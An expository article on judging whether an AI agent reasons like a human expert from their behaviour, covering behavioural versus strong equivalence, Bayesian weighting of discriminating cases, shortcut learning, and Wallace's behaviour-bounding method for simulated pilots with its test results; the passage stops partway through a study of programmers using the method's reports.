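# Checking an AI agent's reasoning against a human expert's by comparing their behaviour

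## What is compared, and what a match can show

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions in response to situations. One common way to check an agent is to give it the same situations as a human expert and record whether the two act alike. Agreement doesn't show how the agent reached its choices, or whether it would still agree with the expert in untested situations. Psychologists and philosophers faced the same problem decades ago, when they began using computer programs as models of human thought, and much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

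Suppose a physician and an agent choose the same treatment for each of twenty patients with pneumonia. The physician works out what is causing each infection and chooses a drug that acts on that cause. The agent chooses one drug for patients in the east ward and another for patients in the west. Their choices match because the hospital usually puts patients with bacterial pneumonia in the east ward and patients with viral pneumonia in the west, and it did so for all twenty. But when the east ward is full and a patient with bacterial pneumonia gets a bed in the west, the agent chooses the wrong drug.

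### Behaviour, reasoning and knowledge

*Behaviour* here means what an observer can record without looking inside the system: the treatments, their order and the time each choice took. *Internal reasoning* means the steps by which the physician or the agent gets from a patient to a treatment. *Underlying knowledge* means the rules, beliefs and goals that those steps draw on. The physician knows about bacteria and drugs, while the agent has little more than a rule about two wards. That difference did not show in the first twenty choices, but it determines what each of them will do with the next patient.

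The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn uses an invented example in *What is Cognitive Science?* to show how little a regular pattern of behaviour may reveal. A box sends English words in Morse code as electrical spikes, with a single spike for *e*, a double spike for *i* and a longer signal for *c*. Because of the spelling rule "i before e except after c", the double spike normally comes before the single one, but the order flips after the longer signal. An observer who didn't know this could easily write a program that reproduces the pattern. If the box sent German instead, its output would no longer show the pattern, but the observer's program would still produce it.

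Two systems are *behaviourally equivalent* over a set of inputs if they give the same outputs for the same inputs in that set. The set is part of the definition, so the physician and the agent are equivalent over those twenty patients, but not over everyone the hospital might admit. Pylyshyn calls this weak equivalence. *Strong equivalence* also requires the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, call this standard "hard" equivalence and use "strong" for a looser likeness between processes.) Matching answers alone can't show strong equivalence, but psychologists can test for it from outside in other ways, such as by timing people's responses.

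### Why a finite record fits many rules

The philosopher David Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5. The obvious guess is that it hands back whatever number it receives. The rule

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n

fits just as well, because for each of those five inputs one of the brackets equals zero. At input 6 the rules part: the obvious one gives 6 and the other gives 126. Input 6 is a *discriminating case*, a test situation in which two candidate ways of reasoning would lead to different behaviour. Trying more inputs helps against this particular rival, but not against all of them. Whoever wants a rule that survives input 6 as well can add the bracket (n − 6), and the same trick works for a record of any finite length.

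In Buller's example, the computer might finish its sum by adding n, or by adding 2n and then subtracting n. The two procedures give the same output for every number, so no input can distinguish them by output. But they pass through different intermediate states, so they are behaviourally equivalent but not strongly equivalent. Buller points out that if one algorithm produces a given set of outputs from a given set of inputs, indefinitely many others do too.

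For someone checking a medical agent, the ward rule is the more serious problem. Like the rule with five brackets, it will fail in some case, and that patient may be harmed. An agent that used unfamiliar steps would fail strong equivalence, but if it still reached the physician's choice for every possible patient, no one would be treated differently.

### From a mismatch, and from a match

A difference in behaviour between the agent and the expert can be evidence that they reason differently, and a match can be evidence that they reason alike. These two inferences need separate treatment.

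Inferences from a match and from a mismatch both start from the premise that if the agent reasons as the physician does, it will choose as the physician does. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, identify concluding from a match that the agent reasons as the physician does as affirming the consequent, a fallacy they find in research on neural networks as models of the mind. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) repeats their illustration of two clocks that look identical from the outside, though one is digital inside and the other analog. Concluding from a mismatch that the reasoning differs is valid if the premise is true.

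In practice, the conditional holds only roughly. Pylyshyn describes a participant who says "oops" and explains that they meant to press the other button. An experimenter would mark that trial as an error, but a log of choices alone would not show it. Some agents choose partly at random, and the physician may read the same chart in March and in June and decide differently. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, a guide to human–machine comparisons, adds that people tire over many trials, while algorithms do not, and that people cannot set aside what they know from elsewhere. A physician who remembers the patient from last year is acting on information the agent never had. Before reading a mismatch as a difference in reasoning, an investigator needs to know that both parties had the same information, and how often the expert disagrees with their own earlier choice.

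Inferring shared reasoning from a match has a different weakness, because other ways of reasoning might have matched too. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a tacit "same strategy assumption". When a network recognises objects about as well as people do, observers assume that it relies on shape, as people do. Image networks of that period relied heavily on surface texture. In ordinary photographs, cat shapes come with cat fur, so both strategies give the same answer. Researchers separated the two with a picture of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, which people see as a cat but the networks classified as an elephant.

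### How much a match is worth

A match therefore supports shared reasoning only as far as other ways of reasoning would have failed to match. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a number on this:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(match | same reasoning) / P(match | different reasoning)

The prior odds are the odds, before the test, that the agent reasons as the expert does. The fraction's numerator is the probability of a match if it does, and the denominator is the probability of a match if it does not. If the cases are independent, each match multiplies the odds by this fraction. The figures below are invented.

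| Kind of case | P(match \| same) | P(match \| different) | Effect of one match on the odds | Effect of one mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.95 | 0.90 | × 1.06 | × 0.5 |
| Discriminating | 0.95 | 0.50 | × 1.9 | × 0.1 |

Matches on twenty routine cases multiply the odds of shared reasoning by (0.95/0.90)²⁰, or about 3. Matches on five discriminating cases multiply them by (0.95/0.50)⁵, or about 25. A starting probability of 20% would rise to about 42% after the twenty routine cases, but to about 86% after the five discriminating ones. It would take about sixty routine cases to raise the odds as much as those five. If every rival explanation were as certain to produce a match as shared reasoning, the fraction would be 1 and no number of matches would change the odds. This agrees with Buller's criterion that data count as relevant evidence only if they favour one competing theory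 over another.

A mismatch counts heavily against shared reasoning in discriminating cases, where different reasoning would lead to different behaviour. Four matches and one mismatch multiply the odds that the agent reasons like the expert by only about 1.3, so a score of 80% on the most informative test available is weak evidence.

The hard part is justifying the inputs. The 0.95 is below 1 because of slips and variation, and the natural estimate for it is how often the expert gives the same answer when shown the same case again. The lower probability is harder to justify, because "different reasoning" covers every alternative, including those nobody has thought of. Moving patients between wards helps distinguish the expert's reasoning from the ward rule, but not from copying the diagnosis in the referral letter. It is also easy to overstate how independent the cases are. Five patients who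 changed wards on the same night, for the same reason, may provide little more evidence than one.

Training can also raise the lower probability. Centaur, a language model trained further on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments, predicts people's choices well across many tasks. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, argue that this fit is unsurprising, since Centaur was trained to agree with people, and that reading a human-like mechanism into it is an "ascription fallacy". They also tried other language models on one of the tasks, a standard experiment on learning from reward. Those models had no special training on the task, only a description of its structure, yet they fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did, in some comparisons with no statistically significant difference. A model can therefore fit human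 choices on this task without special training, though this does not prove that Centaur reasons unlike a person. Richardson and colleagues report a more telling test, in which experimenters removed the task instructions or made them misleading. Centaur often still fitted the choices people had made with the proper instructions, which suggests that it was not using what the instructions meant.

For the prior odds, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* adapts a rule from animal psychology and recommends not crediting a machine with a high-level ability if a shortcut would explain its performance. There is no similar reason to assume that the expert's reasoning is simple. Buller warns against choosing between theories of human thought by their simplicity, citing evidence that people searching a short memorised list go through all of it even after finding the item they want.

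### Two processes out of sight

The physician's reasoning was known in the example only because it was stipulated. In a real comparison, nobody observes it. The physician can describe how they chose, but such reports have limits, and Pylyshyn holds that people cannot introspect on most of the reasoning behind intelligent behaviour. For example, in "John gave the book to Fred because he wanted to read it", readers take "he" to be Fred. If "wanted to read" is replaced with "finished reading", they take "he" to be John. They infer this from what they know about books and giving, without noticing that they are making an inference.

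The comparison is between two unobserved processes, and inspecting the agent's internals would reveal only one of them. The physician may also rely on the ward without being aware of it. The match would then reflect shared reasoning, though not the kind investigators hoped to find. Investigators can also introduce bias when they interpret a result. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) includes a case study of how this can happen when human perception is taken as the reference point.

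### Why anyone wants the check

People often care about an agent's reasoning because they want to know how it will handle new cases. If it draws on the knowledge that lets a physician cope with unfamiliar patients, we have some reason to expect it to cope too. Something close to the ward example has happened in practice. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays labelled from radiologists' reports. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department in all 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

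A pneumonia model might not use the department even though a network can detect it, so the researchers ran a controlled test of the same idea across hospitals. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). When the training data from two hospitals had equal rates of pneumonia, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, so that the hospital strongly predicted the diagnosis, the score rose to 0.899 on new patients from the two training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

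Some correlates would still hold at another hospital. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicted deaths in hospital from billing records, which list what clinicians did on the first day and contain no test results. The model reached an AUC of 0.89, against 0.95 for a published model that used full medical records from other hospitals. Much of the signal seems to have come from the clinicians' own suspicions. A case that could distinguish such a model's reasoning from a physician's is one where the physician orders a test for a dangerous condition and the result is normal. The physician may then rule the condition out, while a model that relies on the order could still report a high risk.

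For purposes like these, resembling the expert is only a means to an end. An agent with different but sound reasoning would also be acceptable, and might do better than the physician. In other uses, the agent is required to work the way the expert does. Trainees learn from watching a simulated pilot in a training exercise, so it has to pursue the same goals as a real pilot, in an order a real pilot would recognise. It fails if it reaches the same final position as the expert by a route no pilot would take.

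## How behaviour bounding compares an agent with an expert

TacAir-Soar is a rule-based program that flies simulated military aircraft in training exercises. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999) report in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* that it could carry out most of the missions the US military flew in fixed-wing aircraft. In a 1997 exercise, it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break. Programs like this stand in for human pilots when there are too few, either as a trainee's teammates or as the enemy. Jones (1994) writes in *Dynamic Generation of Complex Behavior* that the training is realistic only if trainees cannot tell these agents from aircraft flown by people.

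An agent can shoot down the enemy and still not behave as an expert would. For example, if pilots are supposed to get clearance from the command centre before engaging, a trainee flying with an agent that attacks at once is practising with a teammate that skips this step.

Wallace and Laird (2003), in *Behavior Bounding*, proposed a way to compare behaviour over a whole task, and Wallace (2009) developed it fully in a longer paper with the same main title. Software builds compact summaries of the expert's and the agent's behaviour from recordings of each, then lists where the agent's summary differs from the expert's.

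### Why the expert is the standard

If developers had a complete description of correct flying, they could check the agent against it without the expert. *Model checking* works this way. It finds errors in a program by using proof to test whether the program satisfies a list of logical constraints, and it assumes the list is right.

For an agent like TacAir-Soar, a developer would have to build the list by interviewing an expert about how they break a task into goals and steps. Wallace considers such interviews fairly reliable about the broad structure of a task but prone to error in the details. Pilots have little practice at explaining how they fly, and the developer has to turn their explanations into rules without being a pilot. A program could satisfy every one of those rules and still fly in ways the expert never would, so the standard has to be the expert's own performance. Recording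 that performance also provides a check on the interviews, since experts may not do what they described.

The expert and the developer usually apply that standard by watching the agent together in many scenarios. By that stage the developer has fixed the gross faults and the remaining ones seldom show, so the two spend most of their time watching correct behaviour. The expert may also fly the same mission differently on another day, so a single recording cannot serve as the template. Wallace wanted software to do most of the comparing.

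### What a trace contains

The raw material is the *behaviour trace*, a time-ordered record of the form

B = ((s, G, a)₀, (s, G, a)₁, …, (s, G, a)ₙ)

Here s is the state of the environment at one sampling point, a is the action the actor is performing, and G is the set of goals the actor is pursuing. G is a set because an actor can pursue several goals at once, as when a pilot heading for a waypoint is also flying a mission.

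An observer can record the states and actions but not the goals, so the actor has to supply those as *goal annotations*. A program can write its current goals to a file as it runs. A human expert can say them aloud during the task or add them right afterwards, a procedure Wallace takes from van Lent and Laird's *Learning Hierarchical Performance Knowledge by Observation* (1999).

Behaviour bounding is therefore only partly an external method. It compares actions that anyone could have recorded, but also the actors' own accounts of what those actions were for. The program's account can be copied from the goals its rules are working on, while the expert's is a self-report and may be inaccurate.

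Annotations can show a difference that choices alone would not. In the ward example, the physician's annotations would include a goal like "identify the cause of the infection". The agent only checks the ward and would have no such goal, so the two traces would differ from the first patient on. But the software compares goals by name, so the traces would match if a developer had given the ward check the same name as the physician's goal.

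The trace omits any reasoning that the actor neither states as a goal nor carries out as an action. Wallace's examples are look-ahead search, in which the actor works through possible future moves before choosing one, and the calculation of expected utility, which weighs the value of each outcome by its probability. Two simulated pilots with otherwise identical goals and actions would produce the same trace even if one chose an altitude of 30,000 by working through the next ten minutes of flight for every available altitude and the other followed a fixed rule to fly at 30,000.

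A developer could make the search a goal, but the trace would then show only that a search took place. To show how the search went, each step would need its own goal, with the list of unexamined options attached. Wallace thinks this is undesirable and unlikely in a well-designed agent. Traces are limited to states, goals and actions partly by design, because both a person and a program can provide them. A match between traces is evidence that the agent pursues the expert's goals in a similar way, but only weak evidence about how either of them picks those goals.

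### Comparing the sequences directly

The simplest comparison Wallace considers keeps the traces as sequences. The software collects several sequences from the expert and several from the agent, and drops the elements that don't affect what the expert does. It then matches each of the agent's sequences with the most similar expert sequence and computes the *edit distance* between them. This is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other, and each of these edits is a possible error.

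For example, suppose the expert sets the altitude, computes a heading and then sets the heading, while the agent computes the heading, sets the altitude and then sets the heading. The edit distance is 2, because moving "set altitude" to the front takes one deletion and one insertion. The software would therefore report two possible errors. There may be no error if the expert is happy with either order and just happened to set the altitude first in the recorded flights.

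One flaw of this approach is that the recordings would have to cover most of the acceptable sequences to prevent false alarms, and there can be a huge number of these. With s different symbols there are sˡ possible sequences of length l, so ten symbols give 10²⁰ sequences of length 20. Only a small share of these would be sensible ways to fly, but that still leaves a huge number if an expert can do each part of a long mission in several ways.

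The other flaw is that the comparison treats each position in a sequence as a separate choice. It can't take into account that someone has to unlock a door before opening it, so it can't use such regularities to learn more from a few recordings.

CLIPS-R, an earlier system that Murphy and Pazzani (1994) presented in *Revision of Production System Rule-Bases*, did make room for that kind of knowledge. It repairs programs written in CLIPS, a NASA-developed tool for building rule-based systems. The developer supplies test cases, each with constraints on the facts that should hold when the program stops and on the order of observable actions, such as questions to the user. CLIPS-R counts the constraints the program violates, tries various changes to the rules, keeps the change that helps most, and repeats the process.

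In a paper for the Johnson Space Center's *Third Conference on CLIPS Proceedings* (1994), the same two researchers tested CLIPS-R on programs with 15, 93 and 9 rules. The 15-rule program diagnoses car faults. When they introduced one random mutation into each copy of it, CLIPS-R's repairs cut the average error from 11.2% to 0.7%. With three mutations, the error fell from 28.0% to 7.2%.

Their test with the 93-rule program, which identifies nematode worms, shows that a match over a finite set of cases can hide differences between rules. They deleted one rule and altered another, after which the program got two of fifty cases wrong. CLIPS-R fixed both cases without restoring the original rules. One repaired rule still lacked an instruction to remove a fact after using it, and the newly created rule stored its answer under a different label from the original. None of the fifty cases exposed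 either difference, and the researchers concluded that a developer needs a comprehensive library of test cases. Buller's computer, with its inputs from 1 to 5, has the same problem.

Wallace objects to CLIPS-R because someone has to write its constraints. Writing detailed ones is much like writing the agent's rules, with the same opportunities for mistakes, and someone then has to validate the constraints too. Loose ones are easier to write but may miss errors in a complex agent. A developer who knows the constraints could also put them in the agent to begin with. Stating a requirement twice, independently, can still catch a slip in coding it, but it doesn't help with a requirement the developer never learned from the expert, which is the case that matters most for a simulated pilot. Behaviour bounding takes its constraints from the expert's traces instead.

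### Building the goal tree from a flight

The summary that the software builds is a tree of goals, with the actions at the ends of the branches. Wallace illustrates it with a short stretch of flight, which looks roughly like this:

```
Fly-Mission (altitude 30000, patrol speed 800)
    Achieve-Waypoint (AZ-12, low threat, 10 minutes away)
        Set-Altitude 30000
        Compute-Heading AZ-12
        Set-Heading
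    Return-to-Base
        ...
```

The indentation shows which goal each line serves. The software reads the trace once, from top to bottom. It puts Fly-Mission at the top of the tree, Achieve-Waypoint below it, and the three actions below that. The goals active at any moment form the *goal stack*, ordered from most general to most specific. When Return-to-Base replaces Achieve-Waypoint in the stack, the software treats Achieve-Waypoint as finished and merges what it has recorded about that goal into the tree from earlier traces. A goal that occurs under two parents gets a separate node under each, because pilots may pursue it differently in each context.

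After a single trace, the tree is very strict. The pilot performed all three steps in that trace, so Achieve-Waypoint becomes an *And* node, which requires all of them. *Ordering constraints* fix their sequence, and the altitude has only one permitted value. Further traces can loosen each of these restrictions. Each row below gives a separate example.

| Restriction | After the first trace | What the expert does later | Restriction afterwards |
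|---|---|---|---|
| Steps required | All three (And) | Only sets the heading | Not always all three (Or) |
| Order of steps | Altitude, compute heading, set heading | Computes the heading before setting the altitude | Those two in either order, both before setting the heading |
| Altitude | 30,000 | Flies at 20,000 | Anything from 20,000 to 30,000 |

An *Or* node in this tree means only that the actor does not always perform the complete set of steps, not that any one step is sufficient. For numbers, the software widens the permitted range to include each new value and everything in between. For names, such as those of waypoints, it keeps a list of each name that has occurred.

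This loosening is coarse, because once the expert has reached a waypoint by only setting the heading, the tree no longer marks any step as compulsory. An agent that sometimes computes a heading and then fails to set it would still fit, although the expert never did this. Wallace suggests labelling each step "always" or "sometimes" instead of labelling the parent goal And or Or, so that setting the heading would remain compulsory.

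The tree also loses information because the method generalizes each parameter separately. Suppose the expert flies at 30,000 feet when the threat is low and at 20,000 feet when it is high, and the agent does the opposite. Both trees have the same range of altitudes and the same two threat levels, so the software detects no difference. The tree shows which steps serve which goals and in what order, but retains little about the circumstances in which the expert chose one step over another.

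A summary that people can read must involve some loss of this kind, because a tree as complicated as the agent's own program would be no easier to check than the program. Observo-Soar, which van Lent and Laird describe in *Learning by Observation in a Complex Domain*, uses recordings of an expert to learn how to perform the task. Wallace's tree could not fly an aircraft, but a person could use it to check an agent that had learned to fly from such recordings.

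### Two boundaries and three verdicts

The software builds a tree for the agent from the agent's traces and sets it against two boundaries. The *upper boundary* is the expert's tree with all its constraints. The *lower boundary* is the same tree with every constraint removed, so that only the information about which subgoals and actions belong under which goals is left. (The names come from a diagram with the strictest trees at the top.)

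If the agent's tree satisfies every constraint in the expert's, the agent's behaviour is likely to be correct, even if the agent's tree is stricter. For example, an agent that always flies at 25,000 passes if the expert's range is 20,000 to 30,000. If the agent's tree fits the lower boundary but not the upper one, the behaviour is likely to be incorrect. This would apply to an agent that sometimes sets its heading before computing it. Wallace classes the behaviour as known to be incorrect if the agent's tree has an action or subgoal under a goal and the expert's tree lacks it there. An agent that contacted the control tower as part of reaching a waypoint would be in this class if the expert only did so when returning to base. The error report then lists where the trees disagree.

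The pair of boundaries comes from *version spaces*, a learning method that the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published in 1982. Mitchell's method tracks the strictest and the loosest rules that agree with the examples so far, and the two converge as more examples come in. Wallace treats the expert's tree as right from the start and uses the boundaries to grade departures from it, rather than to search for the right rule.

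"Known to be incorrect" is a strong phrase for what the recordings can support. If the expert handles a rare engine fault using a subgoal that never came up during recording, an agent that handles the fault properly will get the harshest verdict. Wallace acknowledges assuming that it is easier to get the structure of the tree right than to loosen its constraints far enough. Developers could also draw up the lower boundary by hand from the interviews, which might cover situations that the recordings missed.

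The verdicts also depend on how much the expert and the agent have each flown. If there are few traces from the expert, the expert's tree stays strict and the software raises false alarms. An agent with few traces also has a strict tree, which may pass merely because the agent has had little opportunity to go wrong, so "likely to be correct" should carry more weight after three hundred of the agent's flights than after three. The agent has to stay within what the expert does but need not do everything the expert does. An agent that flew every patrol the same way could therefore pass, even though trainees might soon learn to predict it.

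The lower boundary contains very little information, yet it excludes many possible sequences. To count them, Wallace assumes that every goal has the same number of branches, and that the actor performs each action once and finishes one goal before starting another at the same level. In a small tree where a top goal has two subgoals with two actions each, the four actions can occur in 24 orders. Only 8 of these keep each subgoal's actions together, because the two subgoals can come in either order and so can the two actions within each.

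A tree with two branches per goal and a depth of four has 16 actions, which can be ordered in 16! ways, or about 2.1 × 10¹³. Its 15 goals each have two children that can come in either order, so the tree allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 of those orders, or about 1 in 6.4 × 10⁸.

This figure describes random orders, and no developer would submit an agent that acts in random order. An agent built from interviews with the expert will already have most of the right goals in most of the right places. Its errors are more likely to be a missing step or two steps in the wrong order, and many such errors fit the lower boundary. The lower probability in the Bayes' rule calculation is the chance that an agent would match the expert despite reasoning differently. It is separate from this figure and could be quite high.

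### What the method assumes

The tree works only if the actor's goals form a hierarchy and the actor pursues one goal at each level at a time. A pilot who monitors the fuel while heading for a waypoint is arguably pursuing two goals at once, and the tree can't represent that directly. Soar, the rule-based architecture on which TacAir-Soar runs, doesn't support concurrent goals either. Programmers work around this by nesting one goal inside another, which caused some trouble in Wallace's tests.

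The method also assumes that goals are independent, meaning that how an actor achieves one does not restrict how they achieve another elsewhere in the tree. This greatly reduces the number of observations needed. In Wallace's example, a task has two goals with four ways to achieve each, which makes sixteen combinations. Comparing whole sequences would require observing all sixteen, but the tree requires only four observations that together include each way of achieving each goal, such as (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4).

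But the expert might only ever use those four combinations, perhaps because a pilot who flies out low also comes home low. The tree would still permit the other twelve, so an agent that flew out low and came home high would pass. The assumption reduces the number of observations needed from sixteen to four by treating the twelve unobserved combinations as acceptable.

Behaviour bounding is built around goals on the assumption that experts and developers can reliably identify which subgoals serve which goals, even when they get the detailed rules wrong. Wallace cites earlier work on building expert systems to support using such task breakdowns. The assumption is plausible for military flying, where instructors teach procedures explicitly. It would be less safe for an expert who learned a tidy hierarchy of goals in training and now acts differently, but still uses the old goals when annotating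 a trace, because the goal tree would then at least partly describe what the expert was taught instead of what the expert does.

Finally, the actor must not learn during the recordings, because Wallace assumes that a fixed body of knowledge produces all of an actor's choices. If an expert drops a bad habit halfway through, the tree merges the early flights with the late ones and permits the habit. An agent that keeps adjusting to its trainees would cause the same problem.

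### How many traces it needs

Wallace estimates the amount of recording with a standard result from learning theory, which gives a number of examples m that is enough to learn a rule to a chosen accuracy:

m ≥ (1/ε) [ln |H| + ln (1/δ)]

H is the set of all rules the learner might have to choose between, and |H| is its size. The permitted error, ε, is the proportion of future cases that the learned rule may get wrong. The result is probabilistic because an unlucky set of examples can always mislead the learner. The permitted chance of learning a rule whose error exceeds ε is δ.

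Here each rule is a possible set of constraints on a tree with N nodes. Each node is either And or Or, which gives 2 to the power N possibilities. Each node might also have to come before any of the others, which gives at most 2 to the power N². Multiplying these and taking the logarithm turns the formula into

m ≥ (1/ε) [(N² + N) ln 2 + ln (1/δ)]

One of the agents in Wallace's tests had a tree with 32 nodes, so N² + N is 1,056. Multiplying this by ln 2 gives about 732. For an allowed error of 10% (ε = 0.1) and a 5% chance of doing worse (δ = 0.05), adding ln 20, or about 3, and multiplying by ten gives roughly 7,350 traces.

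Recording an expert pilot 7,350 times is impractical, but that figure is a worst case. It allows for an ordering constraint between any two nodes, whereas the tree only has constraints between children of the same goal. If no goal had more than four children, each node could come before at most three others, so the N² term would shrink to 3N and the same calculation would give about 920 traces. Fewer might be enough in practice, because the formula gives a number that is sufficient whatever the expert's habits are.

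Wallace uses the formula only to show that the amount of recording needed grows polynomially with the size of the tree, whereas for whole sequences it can grow exponentially. The time to add a trace to the tree also grows polynomially. The count of possible rules omits parameter ranges and rests on the assumption that some tree of this form describes the expert correctly. If the expert's goals are not independent, for instance, more recordings will not make the tree correct.

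The permitted error is also an average over the kinds of mission in the recordings. If engine fires occurred on 2% of flights, a tree could be wrong about every one of them and still meet the 10% standard, even though an engine fire may be when a trainee most needs a teammate who acts as a real pilot would.

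## What behaviour bounding found and missed

To measure how well a method finds errors, a researcher has to know which errors are there. That would be hard with a human pilot as the expert, because nobody can directly compare the pilot's knowledge with the agent's rules. Wallace therefore tested behaviour bounding with a program as the expert. The program ran on Soar, as TacAir-Soar does, and the "novices" were copies of it with part of their knowledge corrupted at random.

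### A program in place of the expert

Because each novice shared most of its knowledge with the expert, Wallace could look up where the two differed and check whether comparing their traces had detected the consequences. The two programs ran on the same architecture and differed only in the corrupted part of the novice's knowledge, so any real difference in how they did the task had to come from that part, not from a slip or a memory of another flight.

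No human expert supplied a trace in any of these tests. The programs used identical names for their goals, whereas a pilot might leave some goals out or give one goal two names. Wallace acknowledges that the design may favour behaviour that is easy to program, and that random corruption may not resemble the mistakes developers make. On the second point, Wallace argues that the software compares only behaviour, and that the corrupted copies produced every type of visible error on Wallace's list. However, this doesn't show how often each type would occur in a real project.

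Wallace drew the recorded traces at random from those each program could produce, then made sure that every predicted error occurred in at least one of them. The tests therefore measure whether the software detects an error that is in the traces, but not how long a developer would have to record before a rare error turned up.

Cataloguing the errors in each trace by hand took most of the effort. To get more out of the catalogued traces, Wallace split those from each expert and novice into subsets and compared each of the expert's subsets with each of the novice's. All the comparisons for one novice make up an experiment family.

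### Scoring the reports

Suppose the expert spots an enemy aircraft, asks the command centre for clearance and then engages. An agent that contacts its wingman instead of the command centre has substituted one action for another, and an agent that engages at once has omitted a step. An agent that gets clearance but flies on to its waypoint before turning back to fight has added a step. Wallace also counts compound errors, such as two steps in swapped order, and tracks which errors led to others, since an agent that picks the wrong goal may then make many more errors.

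Two measures summarise how well a report covers the catalogued errors:

sensitivity = true errors detected / (true errors detected + true errors missed)

report density = true errors detected / differences listed in the report

Sensitivity ranges from 0, when the report covers none of the catalogued errors, to 1, when it covers all of them. A density below 1 means the report contains false alarms. Density can exceed 1 because a correctly reported compound error earns credit for itself and for each simple error it is made of.

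Missed errors are counted differently from detected ones, because the score includes only the smallest number of extra errors that would have covered them all. For example, a novice might swap two steps in one place and two more in another, with each swap consisting of two simple errors. A report that lists only the first swap is scored as detecting three errors and missing one, which gives a sensitivity of 0.75 even though it found one fault out of two. Sensitivity is therefore not the share of faults found, and the counting favours any method that can report compound errors.

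For comparison, Wallace ran two versions of the edit-distance method, one on the sequence of actions and one on the sequence of goals. The tests took place in two simulated environments.

| | Object retrieval | Urban combat |
|---|---|---|
| World | Grid, no outside events | 3-D video game, frequent outside events |
| Goals and actions in the tree | 32 | 44 |
| Maximum depth of the tree | 5 | 6 |
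| Goals and actions per trace | 20–30 | 30–200 |
| States per trace | About 65 | About 4,000 |
| Experiment families | 7 | 6 |

### An order the tree could not hold

In object retrieval, an agent moves around a grid to find and collect a particular object. The world is simple, but the test was not trivial, because planning a route depends on information that the goal tree doesn't fully contain. Behaviour bounding was at least as sensitive as both sequence methods in six of the seven families.

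In the seventh, the expert had two ways of achieving goal P. Sometimes it pursued subgoal A, then B, then A again, and sometimes just A and then B. It never pursued just B and then A. The corrupted copy behaved differently, but its tree was identical to the expert's and the software reported nothing.

This happens because the tree has only one node for each name under a given goal, so both occurrences of A in the sequence A, B, A share a node. One occurrence comes before B and the other comes after it, which rules out both "B before A" and "A before B" as constraints. The tree therefore records only that P requires A and B in any order, and B followed by A satisfies that.

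This could matter if, for example, A is a call to the control tower and B is a landing. The expert always calls for permission before landing, and sometimes calls again afterwards to report that the runway is clear. An agent that landed without permission and then called the tower would pass.

More recordings of the expert would not help, because they can only loosen the tree's constraints. The method that compared sequences of goals found the error easily because it kept the order of the goals.

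Wallace describes a possible repair that uses the "always" and "sometimes" labels and adds two subgoals, C and D, under P. The expert always does C (A followed by B) and sometimes follows it with D (a second A), so B can no longer come first. But the agent's own goals would have to change to include C and D, and a human expert would have to announce them while flying, though they exist only to make the tree work. A developer would also need to know about the problem before adding them. The other option is to let the tree hold several nodes with the same name, but then it could grow with the length of each trace and would need more recordings before its constraints loosened enough.

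### Urban combat and opportunistic actions

The urban-combat simulation was a harder and fairer test because it was built independently of the research on comparing behaviour. It ran on top of Unreal, a commercial video game, and events outside the agent's control happened often.

Behaviour bounding detected none of the true errors in two of the six families. Wallace again traces this to a part of the tree that had become too general. The sequence methods more often detected none. In some families they were more sensitive than behaviour bounding, but they reported so many false alarms that their usefulness was doubtful.

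Where behaviour bounding detected true errors, its report density averaged about 0.2, or roughly one true error for every five differences listed. Since one correct entry can count for several errors, at least four in five entries were false alarms, meaning differences that did not correspond to any fault in the novice's knowledge. This happened even though both the expert and the novice were programs, which do not tire or make slips of the finger. Someone using the method on a real project would have to check each entry against the recordings or the agent's rules.

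Some false alarms came from what Soar programmers call *floating operators*, opportunistic actions that respond to events and don't serve the agent's current goal. For example, a simulated soldier might reload whenever its weapon is empty, whether it is searching a room or crossing a street. The trace records the reloading under whichever goal is active.

This can cause both false alarms and missed errors. If the expert happened to reload in a room and the novice in a street, their trees have different structures, and the software gives the novice its worst rating even though both followed the same rule. If the expert reloads during one room search but not the next, the software marks the goal Or instead of And, which makes its steps look optional. The software then misses the error if a novice skips a step the expert never skips.

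When Wallace left floating operators out of the comparison, average density rose from 0.18 to 0.35. A developer would then check about three entries per true error instead of five or six. Both averages exclude the two families with no detected errors. Counting those families as zero would lower the averages to about 0.12 and 0.23.

If the operators are left out, nobody checks how the agent reacts to surprises, and those reactions may be much of what a trainee needs from it in a combat simulation. Wallace argues that the tree might have missed errors in them anyway. Alternatively, the developer could tag such actions in advance so that the software can treat them separately, though this would add some work for each agent.

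### Whether the reports help programmers

A report with false alarms may still save time if it points to the right part of the program. To test this, Wallace asked five programmers from a Soar research group, each with at least six months' experience, to repair two faulty agents. Each programmer had the behaviour-bounding report for one agent and used only their normal debugging tools for the other. Wallace varied the order and which agent came with the report. The programmers had never seen such a report, so they got a 15-minute tutorial.

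The correct agent came from the object-retrieval task and had 78 rules. One faulty version had an extra rule that made it perform a different sequence of actions. The other lacked a rule for choosing between options, so it gave a goal and an action the wrong details. Both still found the object, so a test of the end result alone would have passed them every time.

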